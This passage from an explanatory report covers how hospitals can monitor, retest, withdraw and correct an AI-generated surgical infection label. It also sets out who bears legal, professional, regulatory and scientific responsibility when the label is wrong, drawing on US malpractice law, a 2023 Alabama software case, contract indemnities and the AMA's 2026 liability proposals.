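| Flags in eight weeks | 73 | 47 or fewer | 42% fewer flags |
| PPV, one month | 15 of 40 | 5 or fewer of 40 | From 38% to 10% |
| PPV, three months | 46 of 120 | 29 or fewer of 120 | From 38% to 21% |

The charts detect breakdowns well but often miss moderate declines. Tighter limits would detect smaller changes but also cause more false alarms about the tool.

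Some serious faults are hard to detect. If the label's sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, it would miss 80 infections a year instead of 20, but the number of flags would fall by only 13% and the PPV would be 29%. In any one period, the eight-week count would have about a 2% chance of detecting the problem, and the three-month PPV about a 12% chance.

### The cases nobody sees

Clinicians' feedback won't fill that gap. At Stanford and Saint-Luc, users rated at most a few percent of answers. Feedback on a label is also skewed towards false alarms, because a specialist who opens a flagged chart can report one, but nobody opens the chart of a patient whose infection the label missed unless the patient comes back. Checking the ten unflagged charts a month doesn't help much either. At one missed infection per 476 unflagged patients, staff would find one about every four years.

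One-sided feedback can even make the tool worse. If the team revises the prompt whenever specialists complain, nearly all the complaints will be about false alarms, and each revision will make the tool less likely to return "yes". It could end up like the strict version of the label described earlier, which scores better on every measure based on flagged charts but misses three times as many infections.

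*Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) warns that complaints and reports of serious harm are unlikely to be enough on their own. The hospital also needs to keep finding infections without using the label, for example through positive wound cultures, readmissions or surgeons' reports. If it finds half of its 200 annual infections this way, it has 25 each quarter to check against the label. The chance that the label misses seven or more of those 25 is only about 1% if its sensitivity is 90%, but 93% if its sensitivity has fallen to 60%.

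This check takes little effort and detects the fault that both control charts would probably miss. But the label may detect infections with a positive culture more easily than others, so the result is better for spotting a change than for estimating the true sensitivity.

### Retesting when the model changes

Model providers retire old versions on their own schedule. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its main models but as little as two weeks for previews, while Anthropic promises at least 60 days. After the shutdown date, requests to the old model fail. Kim estimated from public GitHub projects that 82% of switches away from retired models came after the shutdown. Many of those projects are hobbies or little-used programs, so hospitals may switch sooner.

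In about 8% of the genuine changes, the program had been failing silently. One app that identified dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time. A program that produces the infection label could fail in the same way by treating every error message as "no". A hospital that runs an open model on its own computers can keep the old version indefinitely, which removes this risk but not the others.

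Before switching models, the hospital can run the old and new versions on a fixed reference set of past charts with expert answers. This is much cheaper than the original validation because nobody has to read the charts again. At the fees Ketchem and colleagues paid for an older model, running 1,474 charts would cost roughly $740 to $1,180, compared with about $17,000 for the original review.

The hospital should compare the old and new versions chart by chart, because a higher total can hide new misses. In a set with 139 infections, the old version might catch 125 and the new one 127. The new version could have caught ten that the old one missed, and missed eight that the old one caught. If another clinic treated all eight, the new version has become worse at finding infections treated elsewhere. Running each chart several times helps to separate real changes from random ones.

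The way the hospital chose the charts also affects how a new version compares with the old one. In the stratified sample described earlier, the old version caught 180 of 182 infections because nearly all of them came from charts it had flagged. A new version with the same true sensitivity of 90%, but different mistakes, would catch about 164 and seem far worse unless the team weighted the results.

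*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) recommends testing each update for each type of risk before deployment and sending it for review if the results fall below agreed limits. The developers of Hyperscribe, an AI agent built into a record system, test each change in a controlled experiment before release. *End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) reports that the developers can trace a failure to one stage of the process and fix it without retesting the whole system. A hospital whose supplier updates the model without notice can't hold back the update, but it can run the same 50 charts through the model every week and investigate if several answers change.

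A fixed set of test charts becomes outdated. Its notes use old templates and contain little AI-written text, so a label can score well on them and fail on this month's notes. The set also stops being an independent test once the team uses its results to revise the prompt. The hospital can replace a quarter of the charts each year and run the current version on both old and new charts, which shows whether a change in the score comes from the model or from the set. The hospital still needs recurring local validation on recent patients.

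### Reporting errors outside the hospital

Other hospitals may have the same fault, but they will learn of it only if somebody reports it. On August 25, 2026, the patient-safety organization ECRI extended its Problem Reporting Network to errors, malfunctions and near misses involving AI (ECRI, 2026). The network, which is free and confidential, has collected reports about medical devices since 1972. ECRI's experts investigate each report and tell the sender what they found. If they identify a safety risk, they issue a hazard report to manufacturers, hospitals and regulators.

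By November, ECRI had begun to receive reports about AI, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI also had an FDA contract to help develop a method for evaluating AI-enabled devices in real use. It was looking for hospitals to take part, but its chief executive gave no timetable.

Reports like these can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for and connect similar events at different hospitals. A useful report on the infection label would include the model version, the date and an example note with the patient's details removed. However, reports can't show how often a tool is wrong, because nobody knows how many times staff used it without a problem. If one product has forty reports and another has four, the first may only have more customers or more careful users.

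Many errors will also go unreported. ECRI surveyed 124 people, mostly leaders in quality, safety, risk or compliance. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output they believed was wrong or misleading, 34% had not, and 35% were unsure. Nine percent, about 11 people, reported an error that reached a patient or affected a decision about care. The most telling result is the large share who were unsure, because their job is to know about such errors. Advisory Board (2026) reports that ECRI and a partner organization had already ranked the failure to recognize and report harm fifth among their top patient safety concerns for 2026.

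### Withdrawing the tool

*Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy* (2021) called for a plan to remove a failing AI system safely. It also suggested "sunset" clauses for systems that nobody can monitor, under which they would lose their license after a short period unless they passed validation again. The Digital Medicine Society (DiMe) describes three steps: pause, recalibrate and retire. Health Data Management adds that somebody must have the authority to override the tool immediately, suspend it across a unit and put it back into use. For the infection label, a hospital might let any infection specialist pause the list but allow only the governance committee to restart it.

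When the tool is paused, the screen should show that it is off, because an empty worklist otherwise looks the same as a week without infections.

Staff then need another way to do the work. *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) argues that monitoring is insufficient without such a fallback. The hospital could go back to flagging every patient who received an antibiotic after the routine preventive doses. At the rates Burke and colleagues found in Cleveland, staff would have about 70 charts a week to check instead of nine. That would take a little over two hours at Cleveland's pace of two minutes per chart, or 17 hours at 15 minutes per chart. Staff may also be out of practice. Kellogg and colleagues warn that lost skills can make a model hard to take offline, and recommend that professionals regularly do important tasks without AI.

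The hospital must next find the wrong labels. If it has been running its 50 fixed charts every week, it may know to within a week when the fault began, and it can then use the log to identify the affected patients. A fault lasting eight weeks would affect about 1,540 patients, including 31 with infections. If sensitivity had dropped to 60%, the label would have missed about 12 of those infections instead of three.

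The hospital should start with patients still recovering from surgery, because a surgeon can examine their wounds. It can rerun a validated version of the label on all 1,540 patients, and specialists can read the charts of patients whose label changes. This won't find infections that both versions miss, so the specialists should also look at recent positive cultures. Staff should mark each faulty label in the record as withdrawn and add the corrected value beside it. Deleting the original would make it impossible to explain decisions based on it. Staff should also use the identifiers described earlier to correct copies in notes and letters.

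Researchers who used the labels need the dates of the fault, the affected versions and the corrected values. The dates matter because a temporary fault can create an apparent difference between two treatments. For example, if the hospital switched from drug A to drug B at about the time sensitivity fell from 90% to 60%, and the true infection risk was 2% with both, the label would flag 4.7% of patients on drug A and 4.1% on drug B. Having experts check all the flagged charts would make the comparison worse, because removing the false alarms would leave confirmed infections in 1.8% and 1.2% of patients, and drug A would appear to carry a 50% higher risk. The researchers would have to relabel the affected patients, repeat the analysis and, if they had already published the result, tell the journal.

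## Who is responsible when a label is wrong

Correcting a wrong label leaves open who is responsible for it, and that responsibility can take four forms. Legal liability determines who compensates an injured person. Professional duty is what clinicians owe patients under their profession's standards, which licensing boards enforce. Regulatory duty is what laws and agencies require of hospitals and suppliers, sometimes before anyone is harmed. Scientific responsibility is the obligation of researchers and journals to publish reliable findings and correct wrong ones.

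These responsibilities often fall on different people, as two invented cases illustrate. In the first, the infection label is "no" for a patient whose wound has begun to drain. The clinic calls back only flagged patients, so nobody examines the wound, and a week later the patient is hospitalized with a severe infection. In the second, researchers publish the earlier comparison of two equally safe drugs without correcting for the label's extra false alarms for patients on drug A. They report 41% more infections with drug A, and several hospitals switch to drug B.

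The patient with the missed infection can sue. Probably nobody has a realistic claim over the paper, because any one patient would find it very hard to show that the switch caused an injury. Correcting the paper depends on the researchers and the journal.

### What an injured patient has to prove

In the United States, most claims over medical care are negligence claims under state law. The patient must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and failed to meet it, and that this failure caused an injury. For a clinician, the standard is what a reasonably careful member of the same specialty would have done, and the patient normally needs an expert witness to describe it. A wrong label does not prove negligence by itself, because a label with 90% sensitivity misses 20 of 200 infections even when everyone uses it properly.

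Causation may be the hardest part. Suppose prompt treatment lowers the readmission rate among patients with wound infections from 30% to 20%, as in the earlier example of alerts to surgeons. Of every 30 patients readmitted after a missed infection, prompt treatment would have spared ten:

chance that the delay caused the readmission = (30% − 20%) ÷ 30% ≈ 33%

Courts usually require a probability of more than 50% that the error caused the harm. Prompt treatment would have to cut the rate of harm from 30% to below 15% for the statistics alone to meet that standard. Evidence about the individual patient, such as a photograph showing that the infection was shallow on the day of the wrong label, could still change the result. Some states also allow partial compensation for a lost chance of a better outcome.

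The patient must also show that a correct label would have changed their care. If the surgeon had already seen the wound, or didn't usually read flags, a "yes" label might have made no difference.

Courts have rarely applied these rules to AI in medicine, so Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, looked at software errors more broadly. They analyzed more than 800 cases about injuries and other civil wrongs involving AI or conventional software, inside and outside health care, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Exploring Liability Risks of Using AI Tools in Patient Care*. They still describe the signals from case law as "somewhat faint". A hospital's lawyers mostly reason by analogy when they predict how a court would treat the infection label.

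### The clinician and the hospital

A surgeon who sees cloudy drainage, reads "infection: no" and sends the patient home has a weak defense, because a careful surgeon would have examined the wound anyway. Research on automation bias helps explain the mistake but doesn't excuse it. A surgeon who never saw the patient has a stronger defense, because the clinic's procedure determined which patients came back.

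Clinicians can also face liability for ignoring a correct label. A 2024 policy brief from the American Medical Association listed physicians' liability for the "use or non-use" of AI tools as a priority for state lawmakers. Medical Economics' *Are physicians at fault for AI errors?* reports on a paper that calls the physician's position "no-win", because physicians have to rely on opaque tools and are still fully accountable for the outcome.

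A hospital generally answers for its employees' negligence, although many US surgeons are independent contractors. The hospital can also be negligent itself, for example if it never tested the label on its own patients or gave reviewers too little time to open the notes. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* teaches this subject with a hypothetical sepsis tool that scans 60 factors in each record every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it predicts a risk of 25% or more. Before the hospital had the tool, nurses screened every patient at the start of each shift. A patient with a predicted risk of 24% triggers no alert, so whoever chose the threshold and whoever ended the routine screening both made decisions that affect that patient. A clinic that stops checking every wound because it has the infection label makes the same kind of decision.

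One traditional test of reasonable care comes from a 1947 opinion by the American judge Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose. A person is careless if they skip a precaution even though:

cost of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

The hospital could apply this test when it chooses between the original infection label and the broad version, which misses no infections but produces 2,999 false alarms. Each extra infection that the broad version finds takes about 34 hours of chart review, or $1,560 at the Cleveland Clinic's staff costs. If finding it lowers the chance of readmission by 10 percentage points, the extra review is worthwhile when a readmission does more than about $15,600 of harm. If each chart takes two minutes to review instead of 15, that threshold falls to about $2,100. Courts seldom do this calculation explicitly, and readmission isn't the only harm.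 But a hospital that wrote down its reasons for choosing the original version could give a court a reason other than lower running costs.

Monitoring records can help either side. If a quarterly check found that the label had missed seven of 25 known infections and the hospital kept using it unchanged, the patient's lawyer could argue that the hospital knew about the fault. A complete lack of testing is also evidence of carelessness, so avoiding checks for this reason would be a poor strategy. Alaap Shah, a health care lawyer interviewed in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026), argues that hospitals need to govern their own AI partly so that they can defend their decisions later.

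A hospital also cannot avoid all legal risk by refusing to use AI. A Stanford HAI policy brief (2024) on Mello and Guha's work notes that older decision-support software prevented injuries and malpractice claims, so people may eventually see failing to adopt new tools as harmful.

### Why suppliers have been hard to sue

The patient has no contract with the supplier and may not know its name. *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation, et al*, a 2023 Alabama Supreme Court opinion reproduced on Justia, shows what can happen to a claim against a software company. The case concerned an older heart-screening program.

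In 2015, Joshua Sampson, 29, went to a clinic for heart tests because his father had died of a congenital heart defect. Staff did the tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise, a company in Texas, whose software marked each result as normal or abnormal. The report listed his heart ultrasound as normal. His mother testified that a nurse practitioner told him, in substance, that he had a clean bill of health. Seventeen days later he died of an irregular heartbeat caused by another congenital condition. One of the clinic's doctors testified that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson's death.

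His widow sued HeartWise, the clinic and two doctors. The court upheld the dismissal of her negligence claim against HeartWise, for several reasons. HLC's *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks* highlights the software license, which made the clinic responsible for interpreting scans and making diagnoses, so HeartWise owed the patient no duty of care on those matters.

*Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) mentions only that part of the outcome. The court also revived the widow's fraud claim against HeartWise, because she had substantial evidence that Sampson reasonably relied on the company's statements about its program. A HeartWise brochure promised that the assessment "[e]liminates months of experimentation finding the right diagnosis", but the company argued in court that the program was for screening, not diagnosis. The court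 let the negligence claims against the clinic and doctors continue too, because nobody had properly put them before the lower court, but it did not find anyone liable on any of these claims.

The fraud claim would be less useful to a patient with a missed wound infection, who is unlikely to have seen the supplier's marketing. The hospital will have seen it, and might have its own claim if it bought the label because of a false accuracy figure. Many contracts weaken such claims with a clause stating that the written agreement replaces anything the sales staff said. A hospital that relies on a sensitivity of 90% should therefore have that figure written into the contract, along with how the supplier measured it.

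Product liability law can also make a manufacturer pay for injuries from a defective product, even if the manufacturer was careful. But courts have often hesitated to treat software as a product, and in many states a patient who claims that a design is defective must propose a reasonable alternative. Medical Brief reports that Glenn Cohen, a Harvard law professor, expects that to be difficult with AI. He adds that patients may struggle to learn how the tool works or to prove that it caused the outcome, and that the companies and hospitals may blame one another.

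For the infection label, a patient could propose the broad version as the safer design. The supplier would answer that a list with 2,999 false alarms is not a reasonable alternative for a busy hospital. The patient would also need to know what the model did. The Alabama ruling came nearly eight years after Sampson's tests, and after that long a provider might have retired the version that produced the label. If the hospital hasn't kept the notes the model received, the prompt, the model version and the answer, nobody may be able to reconstruct the error.

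### What the contract can shift

Supplier contracts often contain three kinds of clause that affect who pays. In a disclaimer, the supplier declines to promise that the output is accurate or fit for a particular use. A liability cap limits what one party can recover from the other, often to one year's fees. An indemnity is a promise to cover the other party's losses from certain claims, and either party can give one.

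Suppose a court awards the patient $1 million. The table shows what the hospital would finally pay if the court assigned 70% of the fault to the hospital and 30% to the supplier, and what it would pay if the court held only the hospital liable. The amounts exclude legal fees and apply only if the indemnities cover this claim and a court would enforce them.

| Indemnity in the contract | Fault divided 70/30 | Only the hospital liable |
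|---|---|---|
| None | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Hospital covers the supplier | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Supplier covers the hospital, up to $100,000 | $600,000 | $900,000 |
| Supplier covers the hospital, no cap | $0 | $0 |

The patient didn't sign the contract, so these clauses don't limit the patient's claim against the hospital. They only determine how the hospital and supplier divide the cost afterwards. But the Alabama case shows that a license can affect the patient indirectly, by helping the supplier argue that it owed no duty of care. An indemnity is worth no more than the assets or insurance behind it, so a start-up's promise of unlimited cover doesn't protect the hospital if the start-up goes bankrupt.

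A hospital can ask the supplier to cover losses from faults in the model and from changes the supplier made without notice, while the hospital accepts responsibility for its own record pipeline and workflow. The hospital also needs the right to keep records of each output and to report errors to outside organizations. Small hospitals may have too little bargaining power to get these terms, which is one argument for setting some of them by law.

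### The AMA's proposal and the objections

In the fall of 2026, the AMA published an issue brief that assigns separate responsibilities to physicians, AI developers and the organizations that deploy AI. The AMA argues that physicians shouldn't be relied on to prevent AI from harming patients when so much of its development and deployment is outside their control (Vaidya, 2026, *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI*). It also criticizes indemnification clauses in vendors' contracts (Bruce, 2026, *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients*).

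In November, the AMA called for federal and state laws to protect physicians from liability when an AI product they used as intended injures a patient. Bettelheim reports that the AMA also wants laws requiring AI companies to carry adequate liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. It believes a hospital, insurer or vendor that requires physicians to use a particular product should be responsible for harmful errors that result. The AMA is concerned, among other things, that physicians may have no way to check a plausible recommendation based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis.

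Under the AMA's approach, the claim over the missed infection would be against the supplier, and possibly also the hospital if it required surgeons to use the label to decide whom to call back. The hospital and supplier positions that Bettelheim reports come from a debate about FDA oversight and are not replies to the AMA. Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to be responsible for monitoring performance, because the "black box" nature of many systems makes flaws hard to find. AdvaMed, the trade group for device makers, opposes monitoring requirements that add burdens regardless of a product's risk. If both positions became policy, the infection label might get very little monitoring.

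A more serious problem with shielding physicians from liability is that an injured patient might have nobody to sue. In Alabama, the license helped protect the supplier from the negligence claim because it left medical decisions to the clinic, and a new law could then protect the clinicians too. The AMA wants responsibility to move to suppliers and health systems, but a legislature could protect physicians without making that change. A law that protects physicians should therefore make someone else answerable to the patient, regardless of the license terms.

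The phrase "as intended" could also cause disputes. If the supplier's instructions require users to check every label against the notes, a surgeon who skips that step may lose the protection. If the instructions don't require the check, the protection could remove one of the surgeon's reasons to do it. Human review already misses errors, and the law shouldn't weaken it.

Martin Hilbert, a professor at the University of California, Davis, told Axios that courts around the country are concluding that companies that design, train and deploy AI are responsible for what it does. That may become the usual approach, but the Alabama case, the only medical decision Bettelheim describes, offers limited support for it because the negligence claim against the software company failed.

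### Control and missing information

The AMA's argument depends on the principle that whoever controls a risk should bear its cost, since they are the ones who can reduce it. This works well when the cause of an error is clear. If a supplier replaced the model without notice and the new version missed the infection, the supplier should pay. If the notes never reached the model because the hospital's data feed had failed, the hospital should pay. If the surgeon saw the draining wound and did nothing, the surgeon bears much of the responsibility.

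Hospitals, however, often control how they use a model without being able to see how its developer built it. They will have even less information after HTI-5 ends the federal model card requirement. Suppose the label misses infections that nurses describe in local shorthand, because the training data contained little of that shorthand. The hospital chose the label and decided to apply it to nurses' notes, but it could not have learned of this problem from the supplier's documents.

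Not knowing the training data only partly excuses a hospital, which can still run the label on 30 known infections and find that it missed seven. The hospital also chose to buy a product it couldn't inspect. But testing can't reveal every problem, especially at a hospital with 20 infections a year, and only the supplier hears about errors from all its customers. The supplier, however, can't see that one clinic changed its note template last week.

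A fairer rule would consider what each party could reasonably have found out as well as what it controlled. The supplier should be responsible for flaws in the model, unannounced changes and known errors that it kept from customers. The hospital should be responsible for faults that a reasonable local test or a working data monitor would have caught. Clinicians should be responsible for errors they could have noticed from the patient or the original notes, provided they had time to look. Some errors will still be nobody's fault, and under negligence law the patients they harm get no compensation. Compulsory insurance wouldn't change that unless the law also allowed patients to claim without proving fault.

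### Duties that apply without a lawsuit

Clinicians and hospitals have other duties whether or not the patient sues. The surgeon should tell the patient about the missed infection and make sure the chart is corrected. A specialist who confirms a label under their own name is as responsible for that entry as if they had written it. Where state law requires clinicians to review AI output, skipping the review can be a violation even if the label is right.

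If a label counts as a medical device, federal rules require the hospital to tell both the FDA and the manufacturer about any death the label may have caused, and to tell the manufacturer about any serious injury it may have caused. These rules don't cover labels that aren't devices, so other hospitals may learn about faults in those labels only through a voluntary report to a group such as ECRI.

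The federal nondiscrimination rule applies to more tools. The AMA opposed the section on algorithms when the health department proposed it, but the final rule kept the duty to make "reasonable efforts". That duty could matter if the infection label missed more infections among patients who speak through an interpreter because their notes describe symptoms in less detail. A small hospital has too few infections to compare groups itself, so reasonable efforts might mean asking the supplier for results by group, checking whether the prompt or input includes protected traits, and pooling its counts with those of other hospitals.

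### Responsibility for a false finding

The authors are mainly responsible for the error in the paper on drugs A and B. They chose to compare the two drugs with an automated label, and they could have measured its errors separately for each drug. Many medical journals follow authorship rules that require each author to accept accountability for the whole work and don't allow an AI tool to be an author, so the authors remain accountable even though the model made the mistake.

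The authors depend on the data supplier to tell them which model version produced each label, and on the hospital for the original charts. The supplier may be the hospital's own data team or a company that sells extracted records. If the authors bought a dataset without names or notes, they can't recheck the labels themselves. They should get the error rates for each drug from the supplier before they publish, or leave out the comparison.

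The study's sponsor should budget for chart review, and a company that submits the results to the FDA has to answer the agency's questions about the data. The journal's reviewers can't see the charts, but they can ask for the error counts for each drug and reject a paper that doesn't have them.

An ethics board mainly protects the people in a study. When a study uses old records, the main risk to them is usually a loss of privacy, so the board may have no reason to check a label's accuracy. It has a strong reason to check when a trial enrolls everyone the label flags, because most participants would have no infection and would face the treatment's risks without prospect of benefit.

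An honest labeling error is not research misconduct under US federal rules, which define misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. But falsification includes omitting data or results so that the research record is inaccurate. Authors who learn before publication that the label's specificity differs between the drugs and hide it could therefore face a misconduct investigation.

When the error surfaces after publication, people need to act in roughly this order:

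1. **Whoever finds the error** tells the hospital's data team or the data supplier, and the paper's corresponding author.
2. **The data team or supplier** works out which label versions and studies the error affects and contacts every group that received the data.
3. **The authors** tell the journal as soon as they have good reason to doubt the main result, without waiting for a full reanalysis. The editor can publish a warning, known as an expression of concern, in the meantime.
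4. **The authors and the hospital** recheck the charts and repeat the analysis.
5. **The editor** publishes a correction or retracts the paper.
6. **The authors and sponsor** notify those who may have acted on the result, such as guideline writers and the hospitals that switched drugs.

With 5,000 patients on each drug, the label would have flagged 335 on drug A and 237 on drug B. Checking all 572 charts would take about 143 hours and cost roughly $6,600 at Cleveland Clinic's rate. If the label caught the same share of infections on both drugs, reviewers would confirm 90 in each group, for a relative risk of 1.0 with a range of about 0.75 to 1.34. The reported difference would disappear, and the journal should retract the paper. If the true relative risk were 2.0 and label errors had lowered it to 1.37, the conclusion that drug A carries more risk would stand, and a correction would usually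 be enough.

If the authors don't respond, their institution and the journal have to take over. Even when everyone is willing to correct the error, there may be no money to do it, because the grant has often ended by the time someone finds the error. A research group that buys labels can require the supplier to relabel the affected records at its own expense. A group that uses its hospital's labels can agree in advance who will pay for the chart review.

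### Who decides, checks, records and pays

The table shows a workable way to divide tasks for the infection label. Local law and the contract can change this division, particularly in the last column.

| Situation | Decides | Checks | Records | Pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopting the label | Hospital's governance committee | Data scientist and expert chart reviewers | Hospital keeps the test results and the reasons for its choice | Hospital |
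| Changing the model | Supplier, or the hospital if it runs the model itself | Supplier before release; hospital on its fixed set of charts | Supplier gives notice; hospital logs the version | Each pays for its own tests |
| Confirming a flagged infection | Infection specialist | Specialist, against the original note | Specialist, under their own name | Hospital |
| Treating a patient | Treating clinician | Clinician, by examining the patient | Clinician, in the chart | Patient or insurer |
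| Compensating a patient for a missed infection | Court, or the parties in a settlement | Expert witnesses | Hospital preserves the notes, prompt, version and output | Clinician, hospital or supplier, or their insurers, depending on fault and the contract |
| Using labels in a study | Authors | Expert reviewers, separately for each drug | Authors, in the paper | Research group or sponsor |
| Correcting a published finding | Journal editor, on the authors' or institution's evidence | Authors, with the hospital or data supplier | Journal, in a notice linked to the paper | Sponsor, hospital or data supplier, if they agreed to it in advance |
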